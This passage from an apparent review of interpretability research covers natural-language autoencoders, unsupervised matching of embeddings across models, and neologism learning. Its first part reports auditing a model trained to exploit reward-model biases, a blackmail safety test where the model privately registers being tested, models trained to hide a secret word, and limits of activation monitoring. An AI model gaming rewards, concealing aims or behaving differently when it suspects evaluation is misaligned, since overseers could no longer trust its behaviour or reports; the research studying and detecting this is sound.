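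An AI agent then had to investigate the model and find the common cause of its odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not help. They had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model, probably because the researchers had trained them on ordinary text without the invented documents.

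The researchers had trained the NLA on ordinary text too, yet some of its descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name. Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the misbehaving model, so their weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. The verbalizer may therefore have recalled the study rather than read it from the activation, just as the Hyperdimensional Probe may have supplied "peso" itself. The difference may not matter to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the model under investigation either way. But if the verbalizer recalled the study, its description is not evidence that the model was using that knowledge when it produced the activation.

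Results differed by layer, which is some evidence against pure recall. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, while NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the weights alone had supplied the idea of reward models, the layer should have mattered less. An auditor who picks the wrong layer can therefore miss the hidden aim.

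The NLA did not help when agents could search the text from the first stage of training. They typically searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The NLA also did not help them find many more of the odd habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed with the reason for it.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many plainly false statements. One description of the carrot couplet quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 check the claims in descriptions against the original texts, and found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The writing got steadily worse, which is unsurprising because the reconstruction error doesn't depend on its quality.

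The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. For a text about Korean history, a description is more likely to be right about the general topic, such as records of the Joseon dynasty, than about a particular king or source. False details are usually still related to the subject. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions mainly for recurring themes and check anything important by other means.

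Checking in this way takes a lot of computation, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Running it on every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this as the most worrying difference from a linear probe, which is much less capable of adding such information.

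### Does the model believe it is being tested?

The difficulty is greatest when a description is about a belief. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run it did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model knows that it is in a test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation.

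Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is by taking 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness if the description of any of these tokens indicated a test. Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% of cases in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of real conversations.

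The measure also changed as expected when the researchers intervened. It rose when they pushed the model's activations toward awareness of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all 11. In the blackmail test, however, the NLA measure indicated suspicion of a test less often than the model openly wrote about it. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the tokens next to such a remark had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

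Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and real use, but doubt that it is a belief. A state that registered only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way to all these changes. Their argument seems right. The results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can tell many tests from real conversations, but it is a stronger claim to say that the model thinks it is being tested.

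### Identifying a state and explaining it

This is part of Šekrst and Geld's more general objection, published in October 2026, that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies a state. The text must contain enough to pick out the right activation, but it can be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news wouldn't change the FVE, even though that claim is the part a reader wants to know about.

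Their main example comes from earlier research on Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates a feature for Texas and then answers "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The intervention shows that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The intermediate activation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how Texas comes into the answer. If the reconstructor recovers only the reference to Texas, both descriptions get the same score.

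Šekrst and Geld admit that this is idealized, because a real activation contains much more than Texas. It probably still contains Dallas, in which case the first description would give the better reconstruction. But the score depends on what the activation contains rather than what the model uses, so the first description would score higher even if the model had ignored Dallas and got "Austin" some other way.

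The steering results are the obvious counterargument. "The model plans to rhyme with 'rabbit'" is a claim about what a state does, and changing the word in the description changed the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence comes from the steering and not from the reconstruction score, which would have been the same without the steering. They are right, but NLAs still produced a claim about the model's plans that passed an intervention test about half the time, and the reconstructor supplied the vector needed for the test. This puts the rabbit claim at the fifth level of Shi and colleagues' scale, but not the rest of the description, which also contained the white jacket.

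The reward experiment is harder to interpret. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may act like a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalized. The model would then respond to the addition whatever the original state was, so the result doesn't show that the state was a belief about rewards. A random vector is a weak control for this. A better control would add the same vector at a position where the description doesn't mention rewards. If the answers changed just as much there, the experiment would provide little evidence for the original description.

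Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether true claims in a description help the reconstructor more than false ones. They deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it most, deleting a false but related claim worsened it less, and deleting a false and unrelated claim worsened it least. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

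Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor rewards closeness rather than truth, and that true claims do best only because they tend to be closest. A description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still moves the vector toward Korean history. If the score rewarded truth itself, false claims should have become rarer during training, but they did not. More importantly, all the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims such as "deciding to soften bad news". It supports using NLAs to find out what a text is about, which readers could already check.

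Šekrst and Geld propose using the rabbit experiment's method to test the other claims. An investigator edits the part of a description that says what a state does, then runs the reconstructor on both versions. If the reconstructed vector doesn't change, the score never supported that part, and the investigator should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the investigator can add the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation and see whether the behavior changes as the claim predicts. They also want NLAs to report what identifies a state separately from what explains it.

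This would be a clear improvement, and it would take fairly little work because the reconstructor already exists. It would be hardest to apply to hidden aims and beliefs. An investigator could change "this is a safety test" to "this is a real situation" and see whether the model resorts to blackmail, but the edit might also act as a new instruction, as in the reward experiment.

### Describing the difference between two models

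Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for several open models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested these NLAs on vectors that no text had produced, such as the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman". With word vectors, this kind of arithmetic leads to "queen". In four open models, the descriptions named the expected fourth word in 80 to 87% of cases when the activations came from the words themselves, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

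The activation for "woman" alone might lead a verbalizer to produce "queen", so Blasi Núñez and colleagues also measured the rate on only the cases where the third word alone never produced the answer. It was still 77 to 82%. This rules out a simple association with that word, but the verbalizer might still solve the analogy from traces of all three words, which is easy for a language model.

A more practical use is to find out what further training changed in a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the new model's activation for the same prompt, and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. This method depends on the NLA still working after the change. It did for most lightly retrained models, with little or no loss in FVE. But for versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the FVE fell by 0.31 on average on prompts related to the new training, and for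 a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extensive further training on code, the NLA became useless.

Their main test used models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret, such as "moon" or "flag", with 20 words for each of the four original models. On neutral prompts that didn't mention the secret, the NLAs' descriptions included the right word for most of these models. The best positions for finding the word were often before the user's prompt, so an investigator can sometimes find it before the model has written anything. The descriptions usually included a model's own word much more often than other models' words. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which appeared in the descriptions for nearly every model, so finding either one is only weak evidence that it is the secret.

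Further training on such differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, helped the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B much more than the one for Gemma-3-12B. On models not used in the training, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

NLAs did less well when the change was a broad tendency rather than a word. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to misbehave generally from narrow training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An AI agent used the output of each method to work out what had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

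| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Questioning the models only | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines the logit lens with two other techniques and needs no training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues think the NLA did worse because of its writing style. Its descriptions typically open with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mention the important subject only in passing. The agent then mistakes the genre for the main finding. This style probably began with the summaries from the warm start, which were meant to help a language model predict the next words. Genre is very useful for that.

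### Monitoring models with verbalizers

Descriptions of activations are becoming more important because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports in the December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators may therefore no longer be able to learn why a model misbehaved from its written reasoning.

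Lindsey says that translating activations into text has proved easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and that Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

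## Matching codes to language without paired examples

The methods so far all needed some known connection between codes and words, such as named activations, codebook entries or summaries of known texts. Suppose somebody has activations from an unknown network and a table of word vectors, but no record of which activation goes with which word. Comparing the numbers directly is useless because the axes are arbitrary. But a rotation doesn't change the similarities between codes, and those similarities may be enough to match the codes to words. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe also compared lists of similarities, but they already knew which concept each entry stood for.

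### Comparing tables of similarities

The word vectors for cat, dog and car have cosines of 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car. Suppose an unknown network has three codes, p, q and r, with cosines of 0.8 for p and r, 0.6 for q and r, and 0 for p and q. There are six ways to assign the words to the codes. For each one, we can subtract the similarities of the words from those of the codes and add up the squares of the three differences:

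| p | q | r | Total squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | car | dog | 0 |
| car | cat | dog | 0.08 |
| dog | car | cat | 0.72 |
| dog | cat | car | 1.04 |
| car | dog | cat | 1.04 |
| cat | dog | car | 1.28 |

Only the first labelling fits exactly, so we can tell that r is the dog without any labelled examples. But the second, which swaps cat and car, fits almost as well. If the network's cosines were 0.65 for p and r and 0.75 for q and r, the swapped labels would fit better than the correct ones.

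If the three similarities are all 0.5 in both systems, all six labellings fit exactly. Measuring the similarities more precisely would not help, because they contain no information about which code is which.

### Structure and reference

The case of three equal similarities is a small version of an old philosophical objection. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. In any collection with enough members, we can define some relation with the required structure, so knowing only the structure tells us little more than how many members there are. Hilary Putnam later argued that we could reinterpret our whole language so that "cat" referred to cherries, for instance, and every true sentence stayed true. If Newman and Putnam are right, relations among symbols can't determine what the symbols refer to.

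The usual reply to Newman's argument is that a rich structure leaves few possible matches. For example, ten concepts have 45 pairwise similarities and 3,628,800 possible labellings, but only one labelling fits exactly unless some of the concepts are interchangeable. Matching also compares one particular relation, the cosine, whereas Newman's argument allows any relation.

Matching solves the practical problem better than the philosophical one, because it finds only the best fit among the available words. If p, q and r stood for an oboe, a drum and a clarinet, and had the same three similarities, they would match cat, car and dog just as exactly. Such a coincidence is much less likely with hundreds of concepts, but matching still assumes that both systems deal with roughly the same things.

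### Dictionaries without parallel texts

The idea first worked on a large scale for translating words. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues built bilingual dictionaries from two sets of word vectors, each learned from text in one language. Their adversarial method trains two networks against each other. One maps the vectors of the first language into the space of the second, and the other, called a discriminator, is trained to distinguish these mapped vectors from the second language's real ones. The mapping is good when the discriminator does no better than chance.

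For some language pairs, the method did better than existing methods that start from known translations. It also worked for English with Russian and with Chinese. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), the resulting dictionaries were 84% accurate for French and English and 77% for German and English, about as accurate as those made with known translations. These dictionaries required a great deal of text, because word vectors from a smaller collection were not good enough. Translating whole sentences between distant languages was harder, and experiments in *Bilingual Dictionary Based Neural Machine Translation without Using Parallel Sentences* (2020) suggested that it still required a real dictionary.

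### vec2vec

Matching words is easier because two large vocabularies mostly cover the same concepts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to whole texts. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, and different models usually produce incompatible vectors for the same passage. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate from one model's vectors to another's using a million vectors from each. No passage occurs in both sets, and the user needs only the first model's vectors, not access to the model itself.

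Each model gets an input adapter A, which takes its vectors into a shared latent space, and an output adapter B, which takes them back out. A common network T sits in between. The translation from model 1 to model 2 applies A₁, then T, then B₂, and is called F₁. F₂ goes the other way. Training reduces four kinds of error:

- **Adversarial loss.** Discriminators try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and also try to tell which model a vector in the latent space came from. The loss is high when they succeed.
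- **Reconstruction loss.** A vector that goes into the latent space and back to its own model should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle-consistency loss.** A vector that goes to the other model and back should also come back unchanged. For model 1, the error is ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- **Vector space preservation.** The similarities among translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

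None of these four conditions compares a translation with the right answer. If cat, dog and car were all equally similar to one another, a translator that swapped cat and car could still satisfy all four perfectly. The method therefore works only if one cloud of vectors is irregular enough to fit the other in just one way.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 8,192 passages at a time from one text model to another and checked whether the nearest real vector belonged to the same passage. Across five models, it did in 82 to 100% of cases. Six of the 20 combinations were easy because three of the models are based on BERT, and their raw vectors already matched at least 99% of the time. More impressively, translation raised the match rate in the other 14 from about 0% to between 82 and 100%.

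Training is fragile, however. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but a user who doesn't know the correct matches would need another way to tell which runs succeeded. Removing any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the vector space preservation loss or the latent-space discriminator reduced accuracy for one pair from 91% to about 0%. The same pair reached 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the models, but only 1% with 10,000.

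Accuracy also fell on texts unlike the training passages, which came from Wikipedia and search queries. On patient records, matches between models with different architectures were correct 1 to 60% of the time.

Once a vector is in a known model's space, anyone can label it by comparing it with that model's vectors for words. Jha and colleagues labeled the patient records this way, using 2,673 disease descriptions. For models with different architectures, at least one of the ten closest descriptions was right for 9 to 36% of the records, compared with 76 to 100% when a single model produced all the vectors. They also recovered some information from up to 80% of a set of company emails. A leaked database of vectors can therefore reveal private text even if nobody knows which model produced the vectors.

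The method did worse with CLIP, which learned from captioned images. When matching CLIP's text vectors to those of the five text models, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 72%, and for two of the five it never exceeded 1%. This was still easier than matching texts to images, because both sets of vectors represented texts.

### Matching images to words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to name classes of images using only tables of similarities. They averaged an image model's vectors over the photographs in each class, and a language model's vectors over several phrases for each class name. If X is the table for the images and Y the table for the names, they look for the assignment π that makes

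Σ l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j))

as small as possible, where l measures the difference between two similarities. This is the calculation from the cat, dog and car table, with more concepts.

With ten classes, most combinations of models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best image model, DINOv2, which learns from photographs without captions, reached 80% on one collection and 100% on another with the same classes but larger pictures. Solving the matching problem approximately was often not enough. In one test with ten classes, three standard search methods that usually failed to find the best assignment labelled only 19 to 38% of the classes correctly, while the best assignment labelled all of them correctly.

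The method could also match about 40 concepts accurately, but only in sets that Schnaus and colleagues selected by using the true labels to find classes for which the two tables were similar. This shows that such sets exist, but not that anyone could find them without labels. Computing time also limits the method because it grows with the fifth power of the number of concepts, so doubling the number takes 32 times as long. *RankAlign* (2026) uses the same kind of search but compares the order of the similarities rather than their values. This could help when a cat is more similar to a dog than to a car in both systems, but by different amounts.

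In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues matched individual photographs and captions. Their method sorts the photographs and the captions into 30 groups each, matches the groups by their similarities, and uses the result to guess which photograph goes with which caption. It then fits a rotation to the guessed pairs, uses it to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps 100 times. Averaged over 21 combinations of models, 15.4% of captions ranked ahead of the right one. With 1,000 captions, that would be about 150, so the method finds roughly the right subject but rarely the right caption. The figure is 50% for chance and 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. On the same task, vec2vec was generally close to chance.

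An average of 15.4% combines some good matches with many failures. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a similar set of models and counted a run as a failure if more than 5% of captions ranked ahead of the right one. By this standard, 68 of 105 runs failed. Because all the image models can process the same photographs, and all the text models the same captions, the researchers could then combine the image models' vectors into one space and the text models' vectors into another before matching the two. With this method, none of the 105 runs failed, and the average error fell from 14.6% to 1.0%.

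Much of the disagreement between an image model and a text model apparently comes from quirks of the individual models, which partly cancel out when several models are combined. On ten standard image collections, combining models raised the average accuracy of the class labels from 10.9% to 19.6%, which is still poor.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such different networks agree because, as they become more capable, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

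They expect convergence for three reasons. Fewer codes work for many tasks than for a few. If there is a best code, larger networks are more likely to find it. And training favors simple solutions, which keeps large networks from using their extra capacity for needlessly complicated ones.

They also derive the result for an idealized world made of separate events, in which every event has exactly one image and one description. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. For the best possible network of this kind, the dot product of two codes equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

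PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. For example, if a and b each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.04, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4, and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. In the idealized world, images of a and b occur together exactly as often as descriptions of a and b. A network trained on images and one trained on descriptions therefore learn the same table of similarities, which is what matching requires.

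Colors come fairly close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues found that color similarities learned from photographs and from text both roughly match how alike the colors look to people. But captions leave out most of what photographs show, and some ideas are hard to photograph, such as Huh and colleagues' example of a belief in the freedom of speech.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement in real models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed the 10 most similar images according to an image model and the 10 most similar captions according to a language model, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. More capable language models tended to have higher overlaps. But the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0.01 is chance. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

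### Disputes about the measurements

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores without agreeing any more closely. Many measures give unrelated random vectors a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by randomly re-pairing the images and captions many times and counting only the similarity that exceeded almost all the resulting scores.

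The correction greatly affected measures that compare all the similarities at once. On one of these, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the overlap of nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the items are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds a link with capability only for neighbor overlap.

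Even the agreement on neighbors may be coarse. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbors of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. Among millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between an image model's neighbors and a text model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, so the two models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. More detailed captions improved the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

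Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newest ones no longer followed the trend toward greater agreement with image models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, disagree in part. They found that a language model's score on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.66 with its agreement with an image model when the captions were careful and detailed, but 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, many of which are short and describe little of the image. Scores on math problems showed no significant correlation. So poor captions may explain why the trend seemed to stop, but Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and ten neighbors, so their results don't show that the agreement is more than coarse.

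The studies agree that two text models, or two image models, have far more in common than a text model and an image model. Herbst and colleagues measured overlaps of about 0.5 between two models of the same kind, compared with 0.14 between image and text models on the Wikipedia data and just above 0.3 with better captions. In the large collections of Koepke and colleagues, models of the same kind still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. vec2vec's high accuracy on text models is therefore weak evidence that anyone could label the code of a network trained on, for example, a robot's sensors. Huh and colleagues themselves say that robotics does not yet show the same convergence.

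### What similar codes represent

Philosophers have objected to the hypothesis on other grounds. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' codes are aligned but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models converge to. Huh and colleagues idealize reality as a sequence of events, which is not a representation and so not something a representation could become. Knowledge of how likely the events are would be a better candidate, but the paper argues that they don't explain what such knowledge consists of.

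*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a code responds to dogs and also to foxes seen at dusk, it could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. A second network whose code responded to the same things would match it perfectly, but the match wouldn't show which description is correct. The paper suggests that a better account would look at what a system uses its codes for.

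Like an association map, a label found by matching can depend on a difference between codes that the network doesn't use, and only an intervention would reveal this. For example, the cosines of the cat, dog and car codes depend on both numbers in each code, although the next layer in that example used only the first.

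## Concepts for which no word exists

A network may have a useful concept that people have never named. Most methods of attaching words to codes can't reveal this, because they always return the best label among existing words, even if it fits poorly.

### The nearest word is always some word

Suppose the only available words are cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, 1), and a network has a nameless concept with the code (0.6, −0.8). Its cosine is 0.6 with cat, 0 with dog and −0.8 with car, so it gets the label "cat". A concept with the code (−0.6, −0.8) points away from all three words, with cosines of −0.6, −0.96 and −0.8, but it also gets the label "cat" because −0.6 is the highest.

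A threshold, such as giving no label if the best cosine is below 0.7, would reject some wrong labels but not all. It rejects both of these labels, but a third nameless concept, at (0.6, 0.8), has a cosine of 0.96 with dog and passes. A threshold of 0.97 would stop it, but would also reject many correct labels, since real maps are never that accurate. The Hyperdimensional Probe has a much lower threshold, but can still find only the concepts on its fixed list. Any threshold also has to rise with the size of the vocabulary, because the highest chance cosine does. Chance cosines are small in many dimensions, but the highest of 50,000 in 512 dimensions is about 0.19.

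More basically, a code can lie close to a word and still have an effect unrelated to it. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studies vectors that researchers train and insert into a language model's input to make it perform a task. Training from different random starts gives different vectors for the same task, and the words nearest to them often seem irrelevant to it. The paper hypothesizes that for any text, some vectors have that text as their nearest words but make the model do an unrelated task almost as well as the best vectors can. If this is right, even a very close match between a vector and a word is weak evidence of what the vector does.

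Another way to interpret a trained vector is to ask the model what it means. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this gives more readable results than looking up the nearest tokens, though the model often answers with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant". Verbalizers are similar but need special training, whereas this method only requires the model to treat the vector as a word.

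### Neologism learning

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, turned this into a method for coining words. They froze all the parameters of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, then added one new word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's vector.

The training examples were questions followed by a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer", where ~concept stands for the new word. Each question came with two answers, one that showed the concept and one that was typical of the model. Training adjusted the new word's vector to make the first kind of answer more likely, both in absolute terms and compared with the second. The model never saw a description of the concept. Training changed nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

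They tried seven simple concepts, with 700 questions for training and 100 others for testing. Another language model wrote the example answers, following English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." All seven concepts can therefore be expressed in English, so the results can be checked.

After training, they asked Gemma what the word meant, a method they call self-verbalization. For one-word answers, they asked for synonyms. For longer definitions, they gave Gemma a questionnaire of twelve requests, one of which was to describe what ~concept responses are. They then had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, summarize the replies as a single instruction.

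A model can make up a definition, so they tested each one by putting it back into the prompt in place of the new word. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

(result − ordinary result) / (result in training examples − ordinary result),

which is 0% if the definition changes nothing and 100% if the answers show the concept as strongly as the training examples do. For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers had 42.9 sentences on average, and the examples for the single-sentence concept had 1.2. Asking for a "statement" answer brought the average down to 7.0, so "statement" scores (42.9 − 7.0)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 86%.

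| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% (voluminous) |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% (identical) |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% (unparalleled) |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% (nonfunctional) |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% (tiny) |
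| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked very well except for long answers. They also worked for five more complicated concepts from AxBench, a collection of tests for steering models. One of these concepts was references to islands and places. When given the new word for it, the model explained how to get promoted in terms of reaching the mainland. On four of the five concepts, using the new word worked about as well as describing the concept in English.

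### What the definitions get right

The definitions did nearly as well as the new words on average, but the score measures only one property of the answers. The definition for wrong answers scored 127%. It tells the model to reply with a random word or a random string of characters, among other things, whereas the training examples were answers with factual errors. A judge that rates only how wrong an answer is will score such replies highly, even though they are quite unlike the examples.

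Gemma's replies to the questionnaire were also inconsistent. It described wrong answers once as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" and twice as friendly and helpful, and it described flattery as almost robotic and overly formal. The final definitions therefore partly reflect how Gemini interpreted these replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's definition of the "like" concept came simply from how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies.

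Hewitt writes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe such words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that a model asked about a new word occasionally answered with words it had invented. It also found that new words steered a model better than LoRA, a common way to retrain a model with less compute, when both used the same data and settings.

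*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the new word's vector on written definitions instead of example answers. This suits concepts that people can already define, so it is less useful for discovering new ones. In the original method, a new word can appear in the model's input but not in its output. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains an output vector for the word, and uses a wider range of questions to give the word a fuller meaning.

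### Machine-only synonyms

The most surprising result came from an early experiment with the single-sentence concept. When prompted for ten synonyms of the new word, Gemma included "lack" in its list and falsely described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Hewitt and colleagues took this for a failure but tested "lack" anyway. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, a score of 65%. Its entire recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same wording reduced the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

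They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. Asking for a "record" answer left the length unchanged, so not just any odd word in that position has the effect. But the connection may not exist only for machines, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and leave most of the answer out. Giving people the same requests would be an easy way to test this.

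Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the word whose vector training started from. Hewitt and colleagues chose "accurate" as a neutral starting word for the three concepts about length, and "single" for the rest. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the "like" word they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and even the best of these scored only 5%. "Accurate" wasn't neutral, since asking for an accurate answer already scores 27% on shortness. The synonyms may therefore reflect a vector's starting point as much as what it learned. Training each word several times from different starting points would show which synonyms persist.

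### The case for coining words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines will need new words to understand each other. Its premise is that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. For example, a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative probably doesn't track exactly what people mean by sentiment. Calling it a "sentiment neuron" makes the difference easy to overlook, while a new word would remind people that they still have to find out what the neuron does.

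They also argue that words tend to settle at a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because it would rarely be needed, and a language of words as general as "thing" would convey little. Similarly, a complete account of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a description of its behavior alone is too general. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

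One of their experiments tried to capture one of the model's own concepts. They had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they then asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. But the word did reveal something about Gemma's standards. Gemma often scored refusals lowest, and when asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, it refused, saying the recipe could be hazardous.

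The later study came closer to a concept without an English name. It trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. When the concept was simply short answers, the examples worked better (92%, against 74% with the new word), so the new word was most useful where the concept was hardest to convey.

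Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may always be able to describe a new idea by combining existing words, but think new words are still needed because such a description would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one.

A stronger objection is that a word explains nothing if people can't use its definition. If they understand the definition, they could have used it without the new word, and if they don't, the word only produces a behavior. "Lack" makes Gemma's answers shorter, but nobody learns from it how Gemma represents shortness. The position paper concedes part of this, saying that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

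Contrary to the objection, people can learn a word without a definition. Children learn "dog" mostly from examples, and few adults could define it precisely. A new word could work the same way if people could apply it correctly to new cases after seeing enough examples. Hewitt and colleagues' tests don't show that people can do this, because only models had to use the words. An experiment with chess players comes much closer to showing it.

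### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

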